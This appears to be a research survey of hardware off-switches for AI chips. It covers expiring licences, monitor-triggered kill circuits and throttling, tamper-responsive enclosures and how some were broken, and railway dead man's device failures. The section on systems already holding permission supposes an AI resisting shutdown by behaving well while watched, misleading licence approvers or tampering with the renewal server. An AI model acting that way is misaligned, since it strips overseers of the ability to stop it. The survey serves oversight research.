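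When the paper was written, four devices on sale held the highest American certification for physical protection of cryptographic equipment. To protect AI hardware, engineers would have to adapt that technology to much larger and hotter machines, and researchers have defeated certified devices before.

AI companies may also end up paying for better enclosures to protect their models from the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for companies that want this level of protection. Accelerators that handle the most sensitive models must have tamper protection covering their compute cores and memory, where data must be unencrypted during processing. Chip makers must use anti-tamper methods from design through manufacture and integration. When the hardware detects tampering, its response may include erasing sensitive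 data.

Meeting these requirements would produce much of the hardware an off-switch needs, but for a different purpose. Erasing a stolen accelerator's data protects the model, but the thief might still load another model and use the machine. The draft also lists availability as a security objective, so an owner following it has reason to avoid anything that stops the machines unexpectedly. It classes misaligned AI as a kind of insider threat, but this version has no measures specific to it.

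### A switch driven by an outside monitor

The command approach has produced the design closest to a working off-switch. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton University senior thesis, describes a circuit that disables or slows a GPU when a trusted monitor outside the chip sends it a 64-byte message. The circuit inspects data on its way to memory, at a point hidden from the operating system and the AI model. It checks each message with a secret key stored on the chip and uses a counter to reject copies of old messages.

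Forzani wrote the circuit in the kind of code engineers use to produce chips, and tested it with two GPU designs far simpler than a commercial accelerator. The circuit accepted genuine messages, rejected repeated ones and switched states correctly. The check took about 1,376 clock cycles, or less than a microsecond at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area, about the size of one or two of Petrie's blocks. It would take up much less area than Petrie's whole design mainly because there is only one copy of it.

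The microsecond doesn't include the time the monitor needs to notice a problem and get its message to the chip. Delivering the message may be the weak point. Forzani tried hiding it in ordinary-looking sentences that the GPU would process as part of its normal work, but statistical analysis could pick out those sentences, and decoding them also looked different from normal operation. If the message doesn't arrive, the chip keeps running, so this switch isn't fail-safe, unlike an expiring licence.

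Two related Princeton projects slow the chip without stopping it. In *The AI Kill Switch*, Malek (2026) designed a circuit that cuts off part of a GPU's fast shared memory while the GPU is running. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated many such restrictions on an Nvidia A100. Reducing a resource to an eighth of its normal level cut performance by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. Some restrictions mainly slowed the processing of a prompt, while others mainly slowed the generation of an answer.

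They prefer throttling because a full shutdown disrupts harmless work on the same chip and creates a single point of failure. Operators may also be more willing to throttle a system than shut it down when the evidence is weak. An 80% cut makes the system five times slower, which gives people time to investigate. But the system can keep acting during that time, and access to five times as many chips would restore its original output.

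### From simulation to service

Neither the Princeton projects nor Petrie's papers report tests on a manufactured accelerator. A simulation can show that a circuit's logic is correct, but not how often the circuit will fail after three years in a hot rack or how many chips will leave the factory with a defect in that circuit.

Factories need to test and configure chips before any authoriser has issued a licence, and a test mode left accessible by mistake could be used to bypass the licence requirement. A malicious change during design or manufacture could also affect an entire production run. Ansari considers this a more serious threat from governments than altering chips one at a time, which is slow. Petrie recommends taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips, which should catch a change made to all of them but could easily miss one made to a few.

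Operators' behaviour is just as hard to predict from a design. Their employer may lose a lot of money when licences arrive late, so they have good reason to store spare ones, automate every approval and ask for long expiry dates. Each of these habits makes the switch slower or less likely to act, even though the circuit would still pass all its tests.

Licensing makes regular proof tests easy. Each month, the authoriser could withhold licences from a few hundred randomly chosen chips and confirm that they stopped. This would test the whole chain, from the decision to withhold a licence to the chip stopping, without shutting down the site. Testing a self-destructing enclosure this way would destroy the accelerator inside it.

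Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in controls would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work to displace other accelerators in leading AI development. They assume that chip makers will cooperate, but Nvidia has publicly objected to kill switches in its products.

### How long a stop takes

A chip receives no new licence whether the authoriser has refused one or a cut cable has blocked it, so a chip that can keep running through a three-day outage can also run for at least three days after a refusal.

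Suppose a chip renews its licence every I hours and must be able to keep running through an outage of R hours. Each renewal must then allow R + I hours of operation, so that R hours remain when the next renewal is due. Refusing to renew the licence will stop the chip after R to R + I hours, or R + I/2 on average. If R is 72 hours and the chip renews every 12 hours, it will stop after 72 to 84 hours. Renewing every minute would still leave a delay of about 72 hours.

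Reducing R stops the chip sooner but lets shorter outages trigger spurious shutdowns. Suppose a site loses contact with the authoriser for more than a minute 20 times a year, for more than an hour twice a year and for more than a day once a decade. If its chips could run for only a minute without contact, the whole site would stop 20 times a year. With an hour's reserve, it would stop twice a year, and with a day's reserve, once a decade.

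A second route for delivering licences would weaken this trade-off, since both routes would have to fail before the chips stopped. Petrie suggests using satellite links or carrying storage devices by hand. Petrie and Aarne suggest one-way links that let licences into an isolated site but let no data out. A one-way link wouldn't be enough for the embedded off-switch, because its one-time numbers have to leave the site before the authoriser can sign a licence. The draft from Thiergart and colleagues prohibits external network connections at the most secure data centres, so staff there might have to carry the numbers out and the licences in, and would want long-lasting licences.

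The firmware scheme also requires the chip to permanently record each licence it accepts, to prevent reuse, and Petrie thinks existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. If each licence used one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits could accept only 100 licences in its life, an average of one every 18 days over five years. To avoid this limit, he proposes that the chip request fresh permission each time it starts. Owners could also stockpile licences and keep running their chips after a regulator had stopped issuing them, so he suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they send more.

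Both of Petrie's designs measure a chip's use rather than elapsed time, so an owner could save the allowance for later by leaving the chip powered but idle. Petrie and Aarne mention a secure clock as an alternative, which would make the allowance expire whether or not the chip had been working.

For a chip in a known building, cutting the power removes most of the delay. Opening a breaker would stop the computation at once, and the licensing system would keep it from restarting even if someone reconnected the supply within a minute. This is because the embedded off-switch starts from zero when the power returns, and licences issued for earlier one-time numbers no longer work. The firmware scheme gives less protection, because unused licences stored on the machine would still be valid after a restart.

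### A system that already has permission

Petrie designed the embedded off-switch mainly to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, rather than to shut down a capable AI system. His primary opponent is a well-funded group, perhaps with a secret billion-dollar budget, that has obtained chips. He also considers a government that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession. Expiring licences suit these cases well because they don't rely on an "off" signal, which nobody could send to stolen chips in an unknown, shielded building. A delay of a few days before the chips stop working also matters little when thieves could otherwise use them for years.

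An AI system running in its developer's data centre uses chips that already hold valid licences, so it doesn't need to defeat any security blocks. It can keep computing until someone notices a problem, the authoriser is persuaded to act and the allowance runs out. The designs do little to help people notice problems. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* leaves authorisation decisions outside its scope, and Ma and Forzani treat the detection of dangerous behaviour as a separate research problem.

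Automatic renewal would weaken the switch further. Petrie expects that owners could automate most of the reporting and licence entry, and in one variant of his scheme the regulator immediately signs requests from chips it has approved in advance. The chip would still stop if its licence weren't renewed, but a server would be handling the renewals. Unless a person had to make a new decision each time, the system would keep running even if the people in charge were silent or confused.

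An AI that wanted to avoid shutdown would therefore have more to gain from subverting the renewal process than from tampering with the circuit. It could behave well while anyone was watching, mislead the people who approve licences, or try to interfere with the renewal server if it had access. Physical barriers on the chip don't address any of this. Tamper evidence doesn't help much either, although Ansari reasonably recommends it for treaties between states, where a broken seal found months later can still have consequences for the offender.

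Some features remain useful against an AI. The security blocks treat everything outside themselves as untrusted, including the software that carries their messages, so an AI that controlled the host computer still couldn't forge a licence. Ma and Forzani treat the AI itself as a possible adversary and assume it has broad control of the host's software. To defend against it, they give the throttling circuit no software interface, and they assume that neither the AI nor a human attacker can alter the chip. They acknowledge that an opponent may try to intercept or block a trigger sent from outside. A chip could combine the approaches, using a command for speed and an expiring licence as a backup in case the command never arrived.

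Stopping smugglers also requires less complete coverage than shutting down an AI. A few dozen chips can run a leading model but not train one, so a scheme that missed only that many would succeed against smugglers but could fail against an AI that had already copied itself.

### Who holds the keys

Whoever controls the signing keys can keep all the chips running or let them all stop. Petrie argues that chip makers shouldn't make the licensing decisions, because they might approve a customer to avoid bad publicity. Chip makers could still distribute licences signed by a regulator, but they would keep a separate key for signing firmware, so the regulator would not have sole control.

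Several of the proposals divide the power to license chips among a group, and a licence is valid only if enough members sign it. The number of signatures required determines how many members an attacker must compromise to keep the chips running, and how many must refuse to sign to shut them down. The table shows both numbers for a group of five.

| Signatures needed | Members an attacker must compromise to issue licences | Members who can stop the chips by refusing |
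|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

A majority rule prevents one careless or corrupt member from either keeping a dangerous system running or shutting down everyone's chips, but it requires three members to agree during an emergency.

Losing the keys is dangerous too. If an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, though each backup is another copy somebody could steal. He also suggests different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from a single theft.

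Governments may refuse to buy chips that a foreign authority can disable. Ansari considers this objection political rather than technical and doubts that better engineering could remove it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the model for many of these proposals, inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and has no power to switch them off remotely. O'Gara and colleagues warn that giving regulators too much control could hinder legitimate business or infringe personal freedoms. Petrie and Aarne describe a risk of sabotage, in which a state involved in the design inserts a hidden trigger that shuts down a rival's accelerators or introduces subtle errors into their work.

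They discuss one safeguard against such abuse, a minimum level of performance that no later rule could take away, so customers could be sure that a hostile authority would never disable their chips completely. They see a major drawback, which is that nobody could fix a security flaw in that minimum version without the users' cooperation. The guarantee would also protect an AI system that had escaped control, because the authoriser could slow its chips but never stop them.

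## Laboratory tests of tamper-responsive hardware

Several of the off-switch designs depend on an enclosure that detects an intruder and disables the accelerator in time. The published tests cover smaller and cooler machines, including shop payment terminals, a server, a desktop computer and the cryptographic coprocessors that hold banks' secret keys.

### From lid switches to sensing meshes

When computers began serving several users at once in the 1960s, flaws in their operating systems exposed encryption keys and PINs to other programs on the same machine. Manufacturers responded with separate security modules, which were little more than microprocessors in strong metal boxes. Opening the lid cut the power, which erased the keys from memory. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (2001) describes how manufacturers added light and tilt sensors because intruders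 could drill through the lid, and later embedded the electronics in hard resin. But someone posing as a maintenance engineer could get through the resin in a few minutes and read the processor's signals.

Designers next buried a sensor in the resin. In an early IBM system, fine wire surrounded the electronics, so anyone who broke through would snap the wire, causing the system to erase the keys. IBM developed this idea into the 4758, a card that costs about $4,000 and fits inside an ordinary computer. The sheet protecting its electronics contains four overlapping zigzag conductors. They are chemically very similar to the resin around them, so an intruder would have trouble finding them and would probably break one while removing the resin.

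A monitoring circuit checks this mesh continuously, running on batteries when the computer is off. If a conductor breaks, the circuit erases the keys without using software. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues, 2001) says software would be unreliable and too slow for this. The keys are stored in memory that needs constant power. To erase the keys, the circuit cuts that power and connects the supply line to ground, which clears the memory quickly.

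Erasure is hard to guarantee. Smith, Perez and colleagues (1999) explain in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* that some conditions leave an imprint in memory, which someone might recover after power is lost. Extreme cold also helps memory keep its contents. The 4758 coprocessor therefore monitors temperature, voltage and radiation as well as the mesh, and erases the keys if any reading leaves its permitted range.

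Erasing the keys doesn't necessarily stop the computer. Dyer and colleagues write that a damaged 4758 might still run the same application software, although it could no longer prove its identity or read its stored secrets. That is good enough for a bank, whose other computers can reject the card, but not for an off-switch. According to the installation manual for IBM's later 4769, erasure on that card destroys a key without which it cannot operate.

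Petrie and Aarne discuss making an accelerator similarly dependent by encrypting something it needs to work, such as its firmware, with a key that tampering would destroy. They warn that this may not stop a sophisticated opponent, because one leaked copy of the firmware could unlock all of that opponent's chips.

### What certification covers

The best-known standard for these devices is FIPS 140, which the American and Canadian governments run jointly. It has four levels. Level 1 requires no physical security, and Level 2 requires a basic amount. A Level 3 device must detect physical attacks and erase its secrets. A Level 4 device must withstand every physical attack an independent laboratory attempts, and its makers must supply a mathematical proof that its software is secure.

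Devices at neighbouring levels can differ a lot. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) compare a module that Amazon uses to manage keys, certified at Level 3, with IBM's 4767, certified at Level 4. The Level 3 module has a hard metal case and a switch that triggers the erasure. The 4767 has a mesh and sensors for voltage and temperature.

The 4758 was the first device to pass at Level 4. Smith and colleagues, who built it, say the hardest question was how large a hole an intruder could make without setting off the sensors. Read literally, the standard required the device to detect holes of any size, which no laboratory could test. IBM, the laboratory and the American standards agency NIST eventually negotiated a specification based on the best penetration technology of the time. A certified device could therefore become less secure as tools improved, yet keep its certificate.

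The team also had to show that extreme conditions wouldn't prevent the erasure. The standard let them either test the card exhaustively under those conditions or add circuits to detect the conditions. They chose the circuits because they thought exhaustive testing would probably be impractical for any device with more than one complex component. An AI server has many such components. One member of the team had helped to draft the standard, so the team's account is well informed but not independent.

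A device's overall rating is the lowest it receives in any category. NIST's *Certificate #121* rates a 4758, together with one of its operating systems, at Level 3 overall but Level 4 for physical security. Certificates also expire. NIST's *Certificate #4079* rated the 4769 at Level 4 and is now on the historical list under a routine retirement policy, so its place on that list doesn't indicate whether anyone has broken the card.

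### A break that left the enclosure intact

In November 2001 a team at Cambridge published a way to extract keys from a 4758 without touching the enclosure. They used a sequence of commands that IBM's banking software accepted as legitimate, and the card released keys it was supposed to protect. These could include the keys a bank used to calculate its customers' PINs.

The Level 4 certificate covered the hardware and its built-in firmware. According to the team's FAQ, the operating system had reached Level 3, and nobody had validated the banking software. IBM supplied this software free with the card, and the team thought only a very knowledgeable buyer would realize that the certificate didn't cover it.

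IBM replied that the method assumed a trusted insider with permission to run programs, and that ordinary precautions at a bank would prevent it. The Cambridge team estimated that three or four people in a bank might have the necessary access, though an outsider could also steal one of their passwords. IBM added that the hardware's certification was unaffected. The team agreed and said they remained impressed by the hardware's resistance to tampering. IBM released a software fix in February 2002. The team said they had told IBM about this type of attack almost a year before they published it.

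This case is closer than any drilling test to the problem of an AI that resists shutdown, because the mesh had nothing to detect. An off-switch that accepts only signed licences would give an opponent far fewer commands to exploit than the banking software did. Petrie and Aarne's guarantee processor would have a larger interface than such a switch because its rules can be updated, and a certificate for its enclosure would be little evidence that those rules are secure.

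### Two certified payment terminals

Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined two of the most widely used card terminals in Britain. They bought two of each online, for less than $20 apiece, and used one to study the design and the other to test an attack. Both models had passed Visa's security evaluation. To pass, a terminal had to meet at least one of four conditions:

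- defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal;
- it would detect the insertion of a device to steal PINs;
- inserting such a device would take more than ten hours;
- inserting such a device would cost more than $25,000.

According to Drimer and colleagues, neither terminal met any of them. With some practice, the researchers could connect to either terminal in minutes using cheap everyday items, and read a customer's PIN and card details without setting off the alarm. They repeated the attack on a terminal in a London shop for a BBC programme. They say in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* (2008) that recording and analysing the data required about £200 of equipment and some experience in digital design.

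Most of the protective parts worked as intended. One terminal had switches, a fine sensor mesh covering an entire layer of its circuit board, and another mesh around its processor. Both terminals protected the banks' keys fairly well. But customers' PINs travelled unencrypted between the terminal and the card, along a connection that the sensors didn't protect. An off-switch could have the same flaw if its enclosure protected the circuit that checks licences but not the connection that circuit uses to stop the accelerator.

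Tests of two terminal models can't show how often certification fails, and a cheap terminal is much easier to attack than a 4758. But *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (2009) gives a reason for the failed evaluations that applies more widely. Manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories that test their products, so they prefer cheap, lenient ones. Government agencies approve the laboratories and can withdraw approval, but they appear never to have done so.

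One of the terminals was also described as evaluated under the Common Criteria, an international certification system. Few buyers would know that "evaluated" differs from "certified". GCHQ, the British agency responsible for such certificates, said it had no oversight of the terminal because the terminal had never been certified. APACS, the British banks' trade association, had approved it using a secret report from a laboratory that APACS refused to name.

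APACS kept both terminals in service. It argued that the attack was harder than the researchers claimed, that criminals had simpler ways to make money, and that very few terminals in Britain had been compromised. Drimer and colleagues cite a conviction for a £2 million fraud involving tampered terminals. They also suspect the requirements were unrealistic, because it wasn't clear that anyone could build a small, cheap terminal that met them. Encrypting the PIN would have reduced the need for physical protection, but British banks had chosen cheaper cards that didn't support it.

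FIPS validation has a stronger check than this, since the American and Canadian governments review each laboratory's results. A certification scheme for AI off-switches would need a similar review, because an AI company that paid for the tests would benefit from a lenient laboratory and from an enclosure that never interrupted the company's work.

### The cost of a sensitive sensor

A sensor that can detect a tiny hole may also be triggered by cold during delivery. IBM warns in the manual for its 4769 card that if any tamper sensor is triggered "by tampering or accident", the card becomes permanently inoperable. The manual includes separate instructions for handling, shipping and travelling with the card. Changing a battery is also risky, because losing power could erase the protected memory and make the card useless. IBM therefore tells technicians to connect a fresh battery before removing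 an old one.

These cards also work in milder conditions than those in an AI server. IBM's *PCI Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC 4801, CCIN 4758)* lists an operating range of 10 to 40 °C and typical power consumption of 7.2 watts, less than a hundredth of the B200 accelerator's. Even so, Dyer and colleagues found that the 4758's sealed package made heat hard to remove, which limited the speed of the components inside.

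Raising the alarm threshold prevents accidental erasures but lets some attacks go undetected. If an off-switch destroys the accelerator, each false alarm could cost the owner tens of thousands of dollars, so the owner would have a strong reason to ask for a high threshold.

### Enclosures that supply their own key

Battery-backed monitoring was the usual method for decades, according to *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (2018). The battery adds maintenance and limits the life of the device. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, which presents a battery-free alternative, says these drawbacks and the special equipment needed to make the enclosures have often hampered adoption.

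The alternative uses a physically unclonable function (PUF), a measurable property that differs between objects because of tiny manufacturing variations. In *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022) studied a mesh of overlapping copper electrodes. When the device starts, a circuit measures 128 differences in capacitance, the ability to store electric charge, across the mesh. The circuit sorts each reading into one of a fixed number of bands, then combines the bands with stored correction data to reconstruct a secret key. That key decrypts the device's other keys, so if drilling changes the readings enough, the device can't decrypt anything.

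Ordinary use also changes the readings. The circuit's scale runs from −10,000 to 10,000, and the earlier design used bands 500 points wide. Random noise had a standard deviation of 129 points. Warming the mesh from 20 °C to 60 °C moved most readings by up to 700 points and some by as much as 1,500, enough to put them in a different band. The device therefore needs error correction to avoid losing its key when it warms up.

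But error correction can also undo the changes caused by drilling, which would defeat the purpose of the enclosure. Garb and colleagues found that heat and drilling affect the readings differently. After they removed offsets common to groups of readings, heat increased the standard deviation by 207 points and drilling increased it by 787. The damage from drilling was also concentrated in particular groups of electrodes. They designed a code to correct the changes from heat and noise while leaving an attacker unable to recover the key. In simulations based on measured enclosures, the code gave 100 bits of security, which means an intruder would face about 2^100 possibilities.

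These were simulations of a code, and no hostile team attacked a finished product. The enclosure is designed to detect holes about 0.3 mm wide, and other defences would have to deal with smaller ones. The temperature measurements ran from −20 °C to 60 °C, but one commercial module has to keep working up to 100 °C and treats only higher temperatures as an attack. Ageing would also change the enclosure over the years an accelerator stays in service.

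### Monitoring a whole computer by radio

Meshes are hard to extend to a whole server, and a mesh can't be resealed after it is opened for repairs. Staat and colleagues instead put two antennas inside a metal case, sent radio signals between them and recorded the pattern of reflections. Opening the case or inserting an object changes the pattern, and a large enough change sets off an alarm. After a legitimate repair, staff can record a new reference pattern if someone trustworthy confirms at the time that the machine is intact.

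The team used a robot to insert metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty metal box, the system could detect a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside. They then tested a working server for ten days, inserting a 1 mm needle to a depth of 40 mm while the processor alternated between idle and full load. They set the threshold just high enough to produce no false alarms. With laboratory measuring equipment, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions, or 97 to 99%. With radio chips costing less than $5 each, it detected 90 to 108, or 77 to 92%.

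The 117 positions were all in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The needle could reach 170 positions, but the team left out nearly all the others because the antennas barely covered them. If the system had missed all of those, even the best result would have fallen to 68%. More antennas might solve this, though the designers would first have to find the gaps in coverage.

The trial had no false alarms, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the team chose the threshold using the same ten days of data. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, a server that averaged one false alarm every 3.3 days would have a 5% chance of running for ten days without one. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms averaged no more than one per server per century, the team would have needed to run about 300 servers for a year without any. The trial also excluded the vibration,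 humidity and wider temperature changes that a server would be exposed to during delivery.

Several of the same researchers addressed the false-alarm problem in Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*. The earlier system used 7 gigahertz of radio spectrum, which could interfere with other users and break regulations. The new one could work with 20 megahertz, 1/350 as much, but a narrow signal misses more tampering. In one test, which inserted a 0.3 mm needle at 250 positions in a desktop computer, measurements across the full range of frequencies missed none of the insertions, while measurements in a narrow band missed 77%.

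To improve the narrow-band system, the researchers added a panel of 64 small reflectors that a computer can adjust. They then switched on a cooling fan inside the case to test how harmless movement affected the system. The table compares random reflector settings, averaged over 50 trials, with settings chosen to reduce the fan's effect.

| Reflector settings | Fan | Alarm threshold | False alarms | Needles missed |
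|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Off | Set with fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Random | On | Set with fan off | 83% | 7% |
| Random | On | Reset with fan on | 0% | 77% |
| Tuned | On | Set with fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| Tuned | On | Reset with fan on | 0% | 23% |

With random reflector settings, switching on one fan made the alarm almost useless. The second row shows few missed needles only because the alarm went off most of the time anyway. Resetting the threshold stopped the false alarms, but the alarm then missed three needles in four. Tuning the reflectors largely removed the fan's effect.

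The system is still far from good enough to control an off-switch. If it took one reading a minute and any reading could trigger the alarm, a 2.4% false-alarm rate would mean about 35 false alarms a day per computer. Removing the false alarms meant missing nearly a quarter of the needles. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues also tested only one fan, while AI servers have many fans or pumps.

The same team considered an intruder who tries to deceive the receiver. Changing the reflector settings unpredictably made this harder, and in the most favourable frequency ranges the system missed fewer than 10% of such attempts. In both radio studies the measuring equipment stood outside the case, whereas a real system would have to fit inside and protect itself. Staat and colleagues say that any loss of power must count as possible tampering, so a real system would also need a battery.

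### Seals that need an inspector

Tamper-evident seals avoid the false-alarm problem because they don't trigger anything, but Drimer and colleagues say it is difficult to make a seal that nobody can trivially bypass. They also say seals have extremely limited value if users aren't trained to spot tampering. Petrie and Aarne say even Cold War seals can apparently be broken. They still think a cheat would struggle to tamper with a large share of a data centre's accelerators undetected, especially if cameras and other defences backed up the seals.

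Even with poor seals, inspectors could detect cheating on a large scale, but they would probably miss a few altered machines. Suppose an inspector checks 100 of a site's 1,000 seals at random and recognises only one in five of the forgeries checked. The inspector has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one forgery if the owner has forged 300 seals, but only about an 18% chance if the owner has forged ten.

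### Why the lack of published breaks proves little

In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne found that nobody had publicly broken the top-rated devices then on sale. Four years earlier, Staat and colleagues also knew of no public real-world attack on the most advanced security modules. This record is some evidence that the devices are secure. The Cambridge team that broke the 4758 through its software had the skill and motivation to attack the card by any route, which suggests that the enclosure was the harder target.

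However, the record may be short because few people have tried, or because those who succeeded kept quiet. An intelligence agency that could open these devices would have good reason to hide that ability. Manufacturers keep the details of their protection secret, which makes independent study harder, and Staat and colleagues note that companies do most of the design and evaluation. A failed attempt may also destroy an expensive card and leave the researchers with nothing to publish. A 2019 Chaos Computer Club talk, *Physical unclonable functions the future technology for physical security enclosures*, says that people had recently questioned the security of existing enclosures and that manufacturers had discontinued some of them.

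The lack of published attacks should reassure a buyer more if successful attackers are likely to publish. Suppose the buyer initially sees a 50% chance that someone has found a way through an enclosure. If 90% of such discoveries became public, hearing of none would reduce that chance to 9%, but if only 20% did, it would still be 44%. The true proportion is unknown, though governments probably disclose few of their discoveries.

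Petrie and Aarne conclude from the public literature, not from a test, that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. They add that the cost of defeating each additional device is hard to estimate. If it were $100,000, unlocking 10,000 accelerators would cost $1 billion, the entire secret budget that Petrie imagines for the main opponent of his off-switch. Unlocking 30, which might be enough to run a leading model, would cost $3 million.

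## Rail accident investigations of dead man's and vigilance devices

Railways have used dead man's and vigilance devices for decades because a train whose driver collapses or falls asleep can keep going until it derails on a curve or hits another train. Accident investigators in Canada, the United States and Australia have studied how these devices failed. Their findings are relevant to expiring chip licences, where the person who approves each renewal has a role like the driver's.

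### Handles and pedals

The simplest design is a handle that the driver must hold. On the Tangara, a suburban train that entered service in Sydney in 1988, the driver could twist the power handle and hold it there. Letting go cut the power and applied the emergency brakes at once. This stops the train if the driver collapses and loses their grip or walks away from the controls, but holding the handle is tiring. According to the NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation*, drivers reported problems resembling repetitive strain injury. Investigators also heard of drivers using elastic bands or bags to hold the handle in place.

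The Tangara also had a foot pedal, which drivers could use instead of the handle to free a hand. Canadian National (CN), a large freight railway, relied on pedals in most of its locomotives. CN's engineers (drivers) had to keep the pedal pressed to the floor. If it came up, a whistle sounded, and six seconds later the brakes came on. But the pedal needed only steady pressure, so a heavy object could hold it down.

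On 8 February 1986, a CN freight train ran past a stop signal near Hinton, Alberta, and hit a passenger train, killing 23 people. Neither train had braked. A judge, René Foisy, led the public inquiry. *Report of the Commission of Inquiry into the Hinton Train Collision* (Foisy, 1986) found that engineers routinely disabled the dead man's pedal by simply putting a weight on it, and that employees, unions, managers and the regulator had long known this. Witnesses said that some engineers kept the pedal blocked for entire trips unless a supervisor was aboard, partly because holding it down was uncomfortable. Blocking the pedal made every trip more comfortable and did the engineer no harm unless he collapsed or fell asleep.

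In 1985, the year before the collision, inspectors checked the pedals in 5,341 Canadian locomotives and found 750 disabled. Disabled pedals alone put the probability of failure on demand at about 0.14, too high for even the lowest safety integrity level. The true figure may have been higher, since a crew could remove a weight from the pedal before an inspector arrived.

The inquiry could not establish whether anyone had blocked the pedal on the freight train. The engineer died, and his poor health and lack of sleep left several explanations open. CN already had a better device, the reset safety control, which sounded an alarm and then braked the train if the engineer did nothing for a set time. But in about seven years CN had fitted it to only 459 of its roughly 1,800 locomotives. The freight train's second locomotive had one, but CN had put a different locomotive in front because an agreement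 with the engineers' union required the one with the more comfortable cab to lead. Foisy concluded that the train would have been far more likely to stop in time if the second locomotive had been leading.

### A pedal that an unconscious driver could hold down

A pedal can also stay down without anyone trying to defeat it. On 31 January 2003, a four-car Tangara train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, with 47 passengers. Its driver probably lost consciousness soon afterwards, with the controls at full power. About 70 seconds after he applied full power, the train entered a 60 km/h curve at about 117 km/h and overturned. The driver and six passengers died.

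The driver had to hold the Tangara's pedal in a central position, because either too little or too much pressure would apply the brakes. He weighed about 118 kg, and the investigators concluded that the weight of his legs probably held the pedal in that position after he collapsed. Their measurements on this train and five others showed that setting a pedal took 84 to 96 newtons, roughly the weight of 9 or 10 kg. The pedal then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons, the weight of about 4 to 5.5 kg. The specification gave no minimum for this second force.

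The investigators recruited three police officers who matched the driver's height and body mass to test whether an unconscious driver could hold the pedal. The officers sat in a Tangara simulator, with a foot heater fitted in the same place as on the crashed train, and pretended to be asleep or unconscious. Two synchronised cameras filmed them, and the investigators paid particular attention to their feet. The investigators then repeated some of the scenarios in the non-driving cab of a real train running under similar conditions.

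The tests produced five results:

- A person weighing more than 110 kg, with both feet well forward on the pedal, held it in position by leg weight alone.
- A person of the driver's weight could do this with one foot, with the legs crossed and the seat pushed back.
- A person of that weight could also hold it by wedging one or both knees under the console.
- Wedging one or both feet under the heater had the same effect.
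- A limp hand could sometimes keep the handle twisted, but the team could not repeat this reliably.

Tests with three people feigning unconsciousness show that the pedal could fail when a driver collapsed, the emergency the railway had installed it for. But they don't establish how often a real collapse would leave the pedal down. The pedal's position that morning also wasn't directly recorded, because the railway had never put the train's two data loggers into service.

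The State Rail Authority, which ran the railway, had known this for 14 years. In November 1988 one of its instructors reported that "the weight of my legs will hold the deadman during motoring", and that jamming his feet under the heater also worked. The manufacturer first replied that it could not reproduce the problem, but in March 1991 it accepted that the problem was theoretically possible for a driver heavier than 115 kg. Over the next 12 years the railway accumulated letters, risk assessments and studies of adding a vigilance device. The investigators found only one change to the equipment, which reversed the handle's twist direction to protect drivers' health. Five days after the crash, a driver reported that he could override the pedal by wedging his foot under the heater, and the railway treated his report as new information in its documents.

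Routine tests, however frequent, could not have revealed the fault, because it depended on the driver's weight. Drivers checked the basic operation of the system every day, and every 90 days a maintenance engineer pressed the pedal until a light came on. The equipment also worked correctly when investigators tested it after the crash. Nothing had worn out or broken, so this was a design fault, and failure rates don't describe faults of this kind.

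The investigators also found signs of deliberate bypass. Some drivers knew of colleagues who wedged the stick of a signal flag between the desk and the pedal. The team examined a random sample of 29 Tangara cars, and every one had wear marks that matched repeated use of a round wooden peg. In eight cars, someone had stuck a gum-like substance under the desk, apparently to stop the stick from slipping. Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks, but the NSW Ministry of Transport thought drivers were the more likely cause because there were so many marks. The marks can't show how often anyone used a stick while driving, and there was no evidence that the driver who died had ever done so.

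This pedal also weakened other protections. The railway's medical standards for drivers were based on the assumption that the device was infallible, so doctors had less reason to look for a heart condition. The guard at the back of the train could have applied the brakes, but nobody had trained him to recognise a speeding train. He realised something was wrong only when the train didn't brake at the usual place, which was too late. Fixing these problems took a long time. The *Waterfall rail accident* page of ONRSR, Australia's national rail safety regulator, records quarterly progress reports on the inquiry's recommendations from 2005 to 2020.

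### Timed devices and sleeping drivers

A vigilance device is harder to defeat than a dead man's pedal, because a weight can hold a pedal down but can't press a button every minute. However, it takes longer to respond. CN's reset safety control allowed 20 to 127 seconds between actions, depending on speed, followed by about 23 seconds of warnings. A train could run for up to two and a half minutes after the engineer's last action, compared with six seconds after the engineer's foot left a pedal.

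A timed device would probably have prevented the accident at Waterfall. A study for the official inquiry found that the type fitted to the railway's intercity trains would have slowed the train enough to keep it upright, which required a reduction of only about 10 km/h. The investigators cautioned that on another stretch of track a train might reach a dangerous speed before the device could act, so they did not consider it a complete substitute for a dead man's device.

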